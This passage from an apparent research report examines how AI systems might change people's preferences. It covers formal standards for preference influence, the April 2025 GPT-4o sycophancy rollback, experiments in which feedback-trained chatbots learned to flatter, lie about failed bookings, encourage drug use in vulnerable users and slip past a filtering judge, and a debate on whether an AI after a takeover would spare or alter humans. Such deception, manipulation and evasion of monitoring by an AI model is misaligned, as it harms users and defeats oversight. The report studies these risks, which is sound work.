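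Planning further ahead makes the real-time standard more dangerous in this example. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases in which an AI can make a one-way change to somebody's preferences. If the best long-run average score after the change, judged by the new preferences, is higher than the best average without it, judged by the old ones, an AI that follows the real-time standard and plans far enough ahead will make the change. The person's horror at the prospect can only increase how far ahead the AI must plan before it does so. Suppose the man rated his first drugged day at −1,000. Over ten days, his scores on the drug would total −1,000 + 900 = −100, and the AI would leave him alone. Over twelve days, they would total −1,000 + 1,100 = 100, against 60 for ordinary life, and the AI would inject him.

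A defender of the real-time standard can accept this result, arguing that if the scores are accurate, nine days at 100 are worth one bad day, and if they aren't, the scores are at fault. Carroll and colleagues answer that this defence assumes that a life's value is the sum of its moments and that a score from the man before the injection measures the same thing as a score from the man after it, and that both assumptions are contested. Letting the man rate the injection in advance as badly as he needs to in order to prevent it would not help, because the altered man could then raise his own scores in reply, and the exchange would never end. Derek Parfit's case of an addictive drug raises the same question of which preferences determine a person's good, and adding up scores cannot answer it.

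### How the cautious standards fail

Five of the eight standards protect the man in this example, but each of the five fails in some other case.

An AI that follows the initial standard protects whatever preferences it first finds. If it had met the man on the second day, it would have taken his drugged preferences as the initial ones and kept him on heroin. If he had recovered, it would have tried to bring the craving back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically relearning his preferences might not help, because a locked-in person may keep saying that he wants to stay as he is.

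They also describe lock-in without drugs, in a cooking game where a robot can control a person's tastes by getting in his way. Each soup takes three onions and one plate. At the start the person cares only about carrying plates, but he comes to like whichever job he has just done. Under the real-time standard, the robot may block the plates until he starts handling onions, because someone who likes onions has three enjoyable jobs per soup instead of one. Under the initial standard, the robot may stop him from ever handling an onion, even when his help with onions would raise the score, in case he comes to like it.

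Following someone's initial preferences can also make him miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, and he then finds that he hates being a poet. An AI that follows the initial standard keeps him writing, because that is what he would have wanted at the start. An AI that follows the natural shifts standard does the same, because without its encouragement he would never have become a poet and would still want to be one.

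A myopic AI cannot plan a change that brings a reward only tomorrow, but it will make one that brings a reward today. If the man in the ten-day example would rate his first dose at 6 by his present preferences, a myopic AI would drug him, because 6 is more than 5. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with clickbait, where a misleading headline earns a click now but loses the reader's trust later. YouTube explored having its recommendations plan further ahead partly to avoid clickbait. But the injection example shows that planning ahead can create other incentives, so no length of plan is safe in every case.

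The constrained real-time standard and ParetoUD do prevent the unwanted influence in these examples, but they often leave the AI doing nothing. Under the constrained standard, inaction was the only acceptable policy in most of the cases that Carroll and colleagues examined. In one of those cases, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but afterwards she has more energy, is glad she was nudged, and wants the trainer to nudge her in future even when she objects. Under ParetoUD the trainer must stay silent, because the tired Diana's objection is enough to rule out the nudge.

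Diana's case and Bob's are mathematically identical, with the same numbers and transitions. Many people would want the trainer to speak up and the conspiracy videos to stay hidden, but an AI that has only the numbers must treat both cases alike. A reader of Armstrong's post had made a similar point years earlier. If the AI gives somebody a single sock and he then looks for another, the case can have the same formal structure as the heroin example even though nothing terrible has happened.

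Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either risk unwanted influence or are impractically cautious. Their examples are tiny and prove only that each failure is possible, not that it is common. But they also give the AI a large advantage by assuming that it already knows every reward function the person could have. A real AI would have to learn these from behaviour and would also face Armstrong's problem.

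The privileged standard might avoid the problem if the designers could pick the right set of preferences, such as those a person would have with perfect knowledge and calm (their extrapolated volition). But nobody is ever in that state, so nobody can report what they would want in it. An AI generally cannot work out these preferences from behaviour either, because the same behaviour could come from good judgement about one set of preferences or poor judgement about another.

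### Removing the reason to interfere

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, point out that nobody wants to specify which preferences people ought to have. They would rather build an AI that gains nothing by changing preferences, so that nobody has to. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want from it and easy for a deliberate manipulator to damage, as with a person's political beliefs.

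An AI's action can affect its reward along several causal paths. An injection changes the man's body and surroundings, but it also changes his preferences, so that whatever the AI does next scores higher. Farquhar and colleagues train the AI on the effect of its actions along every path except those that run through the delicate part, here the man's preferences. They estimate what his preferences would have been if the AI had taken some default action, and use those to score what the AI actually does. In the ten-day example, a drugged day then scores −10 whether it is the first or the ninth, and the AI gains nothing by injecting him.

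This is close to the natural shifts standard, and Carroll and colleagues classify it that way. It is also difficult to apply in practice, because beyond a single step no experiment can show how much of an effect came through one path rather than another. The AI therefore has to rely on a model of what the person would have wanted.

An AI trained this way doesn't try to change people's preferences, but it doesn't try to preserve them either, so it may alter them as a side effect of pursuing something else. Farquhar and colleagues accept this but require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that unintended changes are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others pull them in many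 directions.

Their suggestion is plausible for a recommender system, but much less so for an AI that has taken over the world. An AI that rearranged people's work, neighbourhoods and prospects for its own reasons could leave them with adaptive preferences, and perhaps content, even if it never had a reason to change what they wanted.

### Telling teaching from manipulation

All these attempts to prevent influence face the same objection, which is that teachers and friends also change people's values, and we are usually glad they do. Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable. Aristotle thought moral education should shape desire through habit. Democracies expect schools to develop tolerance and fairness, and health services try to make smokers stop wanting cigarettes. Carroll and colleagues accept the point and note that influence may be the main benefit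 of an AI tutor or therapist.

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* therefore focuses instead on whether a change of values is legitimate. Her premises are that human values are malleable, that some changes in them seem problematic and others don't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect them. She concludes that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement rules out simply preserving people as they are. An AI that took over in 1700 and protected everyone's values would have protected widespread acceptance of slavery.

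It is hard to say which changes are legitimate. One test is what the person thinks afterwards. Christian considers refusing what somebody wants on the grounds that their future self will be grateful, as a child will one day be glad that a parent kept her away from an electrical socket. But the heroin injection would pass that test too, since the man on heroin will be grateful for it. Christian also suggests that a carer should serve a person's "higher" purposes when purposes conflict. That seems to favour the energetic Diana and the original Bob, but only because we already have a view about exercise and conspiracy theories.

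Kanwal and Tran's 2026 proposal combines later approval with other tests. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. An AI would improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within limits on how it may change the person. One limit is inner coherence, which requires that the conflict between the layers, measured at each moment and added up over time, stay below a tolerance. Another is reflective endorsement, which requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judging by the preferences he has at the end.

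These two limits would rule out an AI that changed a man's cravings but not his values, because the two layers would conflict and he might reject what it had done. They would allow an AI that changed both. Kanwal and Tran also call for well-grounded beliefs, bounds against manipulation, and influence that leaves people empowered under uncertainty. In a case like this, those requirements would have to provide nearly all the protection. Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a starting point, not a complete system.

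A second answer is to judge the change by how it came about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, gives working criteria for whether an AI has distorted a user's values. A conversation doesn't count as distortion if the AI helped the user put into words values he already held, if it corrected a factual mistake and his values shifted as a result, or if he considered the AI's opinion and came to his own conclusion. These criteria separate a good teacher from a forced injection, which offers the person nothing to consider. They work less well for small children, who learn kindness largely through habit and example, before they can weigh reasons. They also depend partly on whether a user keeps some critical distance or expresses regret, and a thorough alteration would remove both.

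Economists have long treated what people choose to buy as evidence of what is good for them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that if an AI can shape preferences, purchases and engagement are no longer independent evidence of welfare. The more power an AI has over what people want, the stronger the safeguards should be. They include disclosure, a way to contest the influence, independent measures of well-being, and the ability to reverse the change.

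Reversibility seems the most promising of these for the man on heroin. If the AI stopped the drug and his old preferences came back, somebody could ask him what he thought of the ten days. His answer would be better evidence than anything he said while drugged, but it would not be conclusive, because the drugged man would be just as confident in his own answer. A test that always favors the earlier self's judgment would also favor the tired Diana's. Many good changes also fail the test because they can't be reversed. For example, nobody can unlearn how to read to check whether learning was worthwhile.

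Another safeguard on ordinary influence is that no one person controls all of it. A pupil has several teachers, along with parents, friends and books that disagree with them, and she can eventually leave school. If one teacher tries to make her docile, somebody else may notice. After a takeover, a single AI could supply her teachers, her books and most of her company, and decide when she leaves school. It could then bring up a contented and obedient population using only methods that would be harmless if used by one teacher among many.

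## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

No AI yet controls anyone's whole upbringing, but hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots trained partly on whether users liked their answers. A ChatGPT user, for example, can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. Developers want answers that help people, but helpfulness is hard to measure, so they use clicks, which are easy to count, as a proxy. This is usually sensible, because people tend to dislike answers that are wrong or useless, but it fails when someone likes an answer that is bad for them.

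The best-known result is sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with its users or flatters them more than the facts justify. This resembles engineered contentment but is weaker. The chatbot gets good ratings by making users feel right without changing their situation. It works only through conversation, so it can shift beliefs, moods and habits but cannot rewire a brain, and anyone can stop using it.

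### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered its chatbot, ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update. Within days it had published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

According to the longer account, several reward signals score a model's answers during training on such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of the user, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

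Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and an honest answer scores 9 for quality and 3 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 4 and 9. If approval makes up a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.8 to 5. If approval makes up half, the flattering answer wins by 6.5 to 6, even though the quality scores are the same. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how it weighted its signals, so outsiders cannot check it.

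Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item on the episode, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

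Before its release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, which compared a small number of users' reactions to the new version with other users' reactions to the old one. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied on much the same evidence of approval that had helped to cause it.

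By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### When approval is the only reward

GPT-4o's other reward signals still restrained it somewhat. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already tested training on users' approval alone in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained chatbot, and had other language models play its users. In each round, the simulated users gave the chatbot's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it to produce more of what had earned approval. They repeated this until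 the ratings stopped rising.

In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and approved if it encouraged them, which it learned to do. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with their opinions, however extreme. The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training.

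A fourth setting comes closest to the forced injection in Armstrong's example, because the chatbot earned approval by first changing what the user did and felt. The user was unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. If he did it, the simulation had him enjoy it, and his good mood could improve his ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit the set-up is unrealistic, because harmful choices do not reliably put people in a good mood.

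Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with only 2 per cent of users vulnerable in this way. The chatbot learned to identify these users from background information about their characters. It encouraged their drug use and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Among 100 users of whom two are vulnerable, giving everyone sound advice might get 98 thumbs-up and encouraging everyone only two, while adapting the advice to the user would get all 100. The researchers chose the 2 per cent figure for the experiment, and it is not an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable.

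Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, in some runs making it three quarters of the data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They then used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge conversations and remove the harmful ones from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The judge often missed this subtler behaviour.

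Standard tests did not expose the problem either. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the manipulative chatbots often scored about the same as the original, and the difference disappeared when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. Extra safety training improved some benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, so a developer relying on the benchmarks might have concluded that the training had worked.

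These results come from simulated users. Testing the chatbots on real people would have been expensive and hard to justify ethically. Most of the results are from small models, but larger models of up to 27 billion parameters developed the same problems.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode uses a common description of sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. This suggests the chatbot has an aim, which neither the episode nor the experiment establishes. Training can make a chatbot tend to agree with people without giving it a goal of pleasing them. When Williams and colleagues let one manipulative chatbot reason in writing before it answered, it nearly always justified encouraging harmful behaviour as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. This looks like a near-miss preference, a distorted concern for people's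 welfare, but the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answers, and the researchers suspected that training had taught the chatbot to rationalise.

The training also did not reward the chatbot for keeping anyone content for long, since it covered only one or two exchanges with each user. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not grow significantly.

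### What flattery does to real people

Studies with human participants have measured milder effects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a person had done or planned to do. Across 11,587 prompts, the models did so 49 per cent more often than humans. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and picked only posts where the community had sided against the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases, compared with zero for the community by design. That human baseline reflects the norms of one forum, although the pattern also held against other human judges.

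They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute, read a reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong, and rated how right they felt. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those with the supportive chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points and 1 to 1.5 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had not.

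Participants also rated the flattering responses 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement. Many described the flattering chatbot as objective or honest. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) likewise cites evidence that people seldom notice sycophancy.

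Part of the gap may come from the comparison chatbot. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues (2025 preprint) instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". After eight rounds of this criticism, a person may feel less in the right than usual. The experiments therefore measure the difference between support and criticism, and it is unclear how much of that difference comes from support alone. The researchers considered a neutral version, but found that people often read neutral answers as agreement.

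Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot. It was an existing version of GPT-4o, and a second pass removed any validating language from its answers. The flattering chatbot was the same model with instructions to agree, and a third chatbot challenged its users. The five studies had 3,075 participants. In one of them, a three-week trial, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations about personal problems or, in a control group, had none. The researchers chose topics in which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

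The table compares the flattering chatbot with the neutral one over the three weeks, using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

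| Outcome | Effect of flattery (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Preference for close people over the AI as advisers | 0.19 weaker |
| Satisfaction with real-life social contact | 0.20 lower |
| Time spent with other people | No significant effect (−0.03) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant effect (−0.08) |
| Intellectual humility | No significant effect (0.01) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant effect (0.06) |

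The two effects that did appear were small. Average satisfaction with social contact was 5.51 out of 7 with the flattering chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one. Much of this difference was associated with a narrowing of the gap between how well people felt understood by the chatbot and by other people. By the end, users of the flattering version felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. This resembles adaptive preferences in reverse, since an easy source of understanding seems to have made ordinary friendship look slightly worse.

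In a study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery in a single chatbot conversation did not make users blame the other person in a conflict or make them worse at seeing the other side. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' results, and may support the suspicion that the critical chatbot produced some of the effect Cheng's team found. But the two teams asked different questions, and someone could feel more justified without blaming the other person more.

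People felt better after individual conversations with the flattering chatbot, but the trial found no difference in emotional well-being between the flattering, neutral and challenging versions. Users' approval of the chatbot was therefore a poor guide even to their own contentment, let alone to what was good for them. An AI that wireheaded people, by contrast, would make them feel content. The trial lasted only three weeks, and nobody knows whether these effects grow or fade over years.

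Flattery can mislead even users who aren't gullible. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a perfectly rational person who asks for evidence and receives only examples that fit what she already believes. Suppose she guesses that a hidden rule allows only even numbers, when it allows any number. Random examples would soon include an odd number and correct her. If a chatbot gives her 4, 10 and 16 instead, she becomes more confident with each example, and she cannot tell that the examples were not random. In the accompanying experiment, 105 people who used an ordinary version of GPT became slightly more confident over three rounds (d = 0.24).

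People can rate a flattering chatbot more highly without talking to it for longer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four chatbot personas: an objective one, an ordinary baseline and two that flattered users to different degrees. Participants rated the objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongest flatterer 4.47, but they averaged about the same number of exchanges with each (3.57 and 3.28). Ratings and length of use are different proxies, and training a chatbot on one would not necessarily increase the other.

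### Users who approved of being misled

Experiments can show what causes an effect, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and at two other institutions, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the study used AI models to classify conversations by whether they could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead him to act against his own values.

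Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, a much higher rate than for conversations about software. In most cases Claude endorsed a suspicion or hope that the user brought, rather than inventing a falsehood, and the user then built on the endorsement.

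The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted values, but they could detect one only if the user recognised the problem in the same conversation, and somebody whose values had changed thoroughly probably would not.

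A separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate supports the same conclusion. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had come to believe something false. Those in which users had acted against their values received a much smaller share, and many of these users had said they regretted it. Ratings were therefore above average unless users noticed the harm. An AI that altered people's judgement so thoroughly that they never noticed would get excellent ratings.

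The share of rated conversations with signs of distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from around June 2025. The researchers could not explain why. New models might have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The study covers only one company's chatbot, and the researchers could not follow a person over time because they examined each conversation separately.

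### What developers changed

After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and planned to have volunteers try some models before launch. These measures address the April mistake directly, because they let a tester's unease outweigh users' approval. The experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests they leave a gap, since a model that flatters only a few vulnerable users can pass a general test for sycophancy.

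Two other plans look less promising. OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon regret, but long-term satisfaction was also the goal of Alice's assistant, which learned to soothe her worries instead of helping her to eat well. OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several personalities for ChatGPT. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flatterer. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the other participants to say their preferred chatbot gave the most useful advice.

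Developers also rely less on raw clicks than the phrase "trained on approval" suggests. Many now train models partly with examples generated from written principles, and with preference models, programs that learn to predict which answer people would rate higher. *Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had a Claude model write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to lead a chatbot to take over a user's judgement. They collected 32 answers to each and had the preference model pick the best. The answers it picked took over the user's judgement about as often as answers picked at random. So the preference model did not discourage this behaviour, but it did not reward it as strongly as users' clicks might suggest.

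Removing flattery is technically feasible, as Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot shows. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to remove it, because users prefer flattery and return for it. OpenAI nevertheless withdrew a model that its test users had liked. But it could do so only because it still controlled the model, and because the people judging the model, including many users, could still see that something was wrong.

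## An AI that cares about people only slightly

After a takeover, nobody could withdraw the AI as OpenAI withdrew its flattering model, so people's lives would depend on what the AI wanted. Training might have given it many aims unrelated to people, and perhaps a slight concern for people as well. Since 2023, a small group of AI safety researchers has debated, mostly in online comment threads, whether a slight concern would be enough to keep people alive. The debate matters for engineered contentment because an AI that cares slightly about people might keep them alive and also change them.

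### What it would cost to spare people

Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) starts from an AI that does not care about people at all. Such an AI could kill everyone without hating them. It could burn the living world for fuel, or build machinery around the sun that captured the light people need to live. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, because they might build another superintelligence that could become a rival. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses exist because some humans like having them around.

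An AI that liked having people around would spare them too, but Soares thinks such an AI would be very hard to build. He thinks making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning AI with human values.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that an AI would gain very little by killing people, between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI. If it expanded its industry as fast as possible, it would wreck the climate and kill people as a by-product, and he guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would slow it by about a month. If the AI plans to settle distant galaxies, some of which are always drifting out of reach, a month's delay would lose it some of what it could have reached, about one part in 120 billion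 if the loss is spread evenly over ten billion years.

A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people would spend far more on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. When the share of resources is this small, even a tiny preference about people, for or against them, would matter more to the AI than what it could gain by killing them.

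*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) likewise says that keeping humans "happy or well" would probably use almost none of a sufficiently advanced AI's resources. In one of the futures it lists, the AI acts as a zookeeper, keeping some people alive and caring for them to an extent.

Making people happy is different from giving them good lives, but both would take few of the AI's resources. An AI able to give people good lives would therefore save little of value by drugging them instead. It also would not need docile people for its own safety. A participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* observed that several superintelligent guards for every human being would use little energy compared with what people get from food. A weak AI in the middle of a takeover might still find it useful to pacify people. Once it was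 secure, it would have little practical reason to alter anyone, so if it did, it probably preferred people that way.

### Christiano's cows

Christiano's case for expecting an AI to have some concern for people starts from how humans treat weaker creatures. He distinguishes caring about cows from having tastes about them. Someone who only liked the look of cows would do better with cow-shaped objects designed to be as pleasing as possible. Humans, he says, also care a little about actual cows getting what the cows want. They try to understand an animal's preferences, and would rather not do something to it that it would find "crazy and perverse" if it understood. People do kill cows for a meaningful gain, but he thinks they would not do it for an arbitrarily small one. He estimates that humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak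 agents exist.

Soares named this willingness pseudokindness. Christiano called it kindness, though he admitted that the word did not fit well. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent confident that an AI would have less than a trillionth of it. Humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, have more than a millionth, so he found it striking to be confident that AIs would have a million times less.

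As Christiano summarises it, Yudkowsky's answer is that human kindness depends on a series of accidents. Early humans needed to trade favours, could not track favours and kinship exactly, and used empathy to predict one another. On this view, aliens might have had similar accidents, but an AI trained by present methods would not. Christiano thinks a long list of causes supports the opposite conclusion. If many separate factors each add some kindness, other minds probably have their own such factors, and the total will vary less between minds than if kindness came from a single accident, just as the average of ten dice varies less than one die.

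He adds that language models have learned to imitate humans, who are known to be kind, and have been trained in a setting where kindness to people is usually rewarded. One opposing argument impressed him. Evolution shaped human motives while humans were not very clever and refined them little afterwards, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. On this argument, enough training on tasks where kindness is a handicap would eventually remove it.

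The cow example is less comforting than Christiano's use of it suggests. Farm cattle descend from wild aurochs, which people bred over thousands of years for meat, milk and docility. Any concern people had for cows did not stop them from breeding cows that were easier to keep.

### The many ways to satisfy a preference

Soares concedes that living people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to satisfy the preferences of existing weak agents "in precisely the right way". But he doubts that an AI would do it that way, because "satisfying preferences" covers many different policies, and he expects most of them to turn out badly.

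If the AI grants wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would use theirs in ways that left them alive and well. The AI could instead act on what people say they want, the preferences their behaviour reveals, or the opinions of people who have not thought much about the matter. Soares thinks most people do not yet see why they might prefer their extrapolated volition to these more haphazard forms of fulfilment, which could leave them "unrecognizable and broken".

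He also asks whether a pseudokind AI would let a baby grow up. A baby wants warmth, milk and company, and has no opinion about adulthood. An AI that satisfied exactly those wants might keep it a baby forever, warm, fed and held. If the AI let it grow up, its present wants would give way to others that it never asked for. A parent would let the baby grow up, but would be relying on an idea of what is good for a child that is not part of the baby's own preferences.

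Soares doubts that humans are pseudokind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that ended with the fish learning the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead. Similarly, he guesses that if humans met a young alien species, they would teach it friendship and not simply grant its wishes. On this account, humans push those they help towards human values, and an AI that helped people would push them towards its own.

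### A helper who is told to stop

Christiano replied that when ordinary people try to help a creature and learn that it hates the help, they try something else. He allowed that some utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, might press on with help that the recipients consider as bad as murder, but he thought most people would ask the recipients and respect their refusal. He imagined a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes that humans will leave them a trillionth of the universe, and another is sure that humans will remake their society in a way as bad as killing them. Christiano sided with the hopeful one, provided that the species can communicate clearly and has preferences about as coherent as ours.

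This deals well with the forced injection in Armstrong's heroin example, because the kind of helper Christiano describes would ask first, and the person would say no.

Soares answered that he had a different failure in mind. People's preferences are not very consistent, so they might endorse every step of a process that ended somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Suppose an AI offers a widower something to shorten his grief, and he accepts. He now misses his wife less and sees less point in strong attachments, so he accepts a treatment that makes him less prone to them. With nobody in particular to please, he then lets the AI remove his remaining restlessness. He has agreed to every change, and he ends up content, solitary and incurious. An AI that followed the real-time standard in Carroll and colleagues' comparison would approve of the whole sequence, while one that followed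 the initial standard would not.

Christiano thought that an AI could avoid outcomes as bad as death without working out anybody's extrapolated volition. He said that in practice, people who respect others' preferences usually also respect their autonomy and self-determination. But respect for autonomy does not obviously protect the widower, who made each choice himself. Soares worried about giving people power before they are wise enough to use it. He gave the example of teenagers, many of whom hold foolish philosophies that some would commit to permanently if they could.

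Much of the remaining disagreement is about how natural the human way of caring is. Christiano thinks many kinds of mind might acquire respectful concern. Soares can easily believe that a mind might want to grant people's wishes within a budget, but finds it much harder to believe that it would do right by them in a way they would recognise.

Soares first guessed that the range of possible motives was so wide that an AI would not even "warp" existing people into something unrecognisable, and that they would simply be dead. By the end of the exchange he was leaning somewhat more towards an AI that keeps people and warps them in a direction it prefers, because preferences about existing agents might be a common result of otherwise arbitrary drives. He thought this argument supported a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, but did not know where he would finally settle. That minimum is low, but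 it applies to almost exactly the outcome this report discusses.

### Care for an idealised human

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a different difficulty. He thinks an AI might well start out with something like human kindness and lose it by thinking. Someone from an earlier age might be shocked that modern people devote nothing to the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Modern people stopped because they came to understand the world in other terms, and "gods" no longer named anything they wanted to look after, not because they became less kind. Habryka expects ideas such as "existing", "agent" and "preference" to break down in a similar way when a much more capable mind examines them, with results that are hard to predict.

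If an AI still cared about something human-like, Habryka expects it would aim at an exaggerated ideal. Biologists call an exaggerated stimulus a superstimulus. Some birds, for example, will try to sit on an oversized artificial egg rather than their own. For an AI that grew out of a language model, Habryka suggests, the ideal might be a mind far better suited to producing internet text than any living person. He calls this very speculative and says he would consider few such ideals human, though the AI might consider them human.

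Living people would fall short of an ideal like this. The AI could alter them until they matched it, or discard them and make something new that did. People could live on as contented survivors only if the AI chose to alter them and its ideal included being content.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, found part of Habryka's view implausible because it seemed to imply that humans, after enough reflection, would let humanity go extinct to use the resources for something else. He expected that most humans would keep alive the people who wanted to live, and that many aliens would do the same for existing creatures. Habryka did think it more likely than not that, after reflection, he would give no special weight to the people alive in 2022. But he was very uncertain about this, and expected the concept of kindness to break down in different ways for different minds. This makes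 it hard to be confident that people would survive, and equally hard to be confident that they would be altered in any particular way.

Vladimir Nesov, another participant, proposed a form of care that would leave people unaltered. In its simplest version, the AI gives people and their surroundings a protected space and never intervenes in what happens there. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly suggested that an AI trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of other beings without caring about humans in particular. It would treat octopus people the same way. An AI like that would not want to make anyone content. It would also do nothing when people harmed one another or, as Nesov noted, when a closed world went wrong by itself.

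### Why preserving people might mean editing them

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case on the If Anyone Builds It website in 2025. They suppose that an AI picks up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, including one for "free people getting what they want". They do not expect this to happen, because they suspect that humans pick up preferences so readily for reasons specific to their tribal past. But they argue that even such an AI would probably not leave people alone, because its preferences would affect one another.

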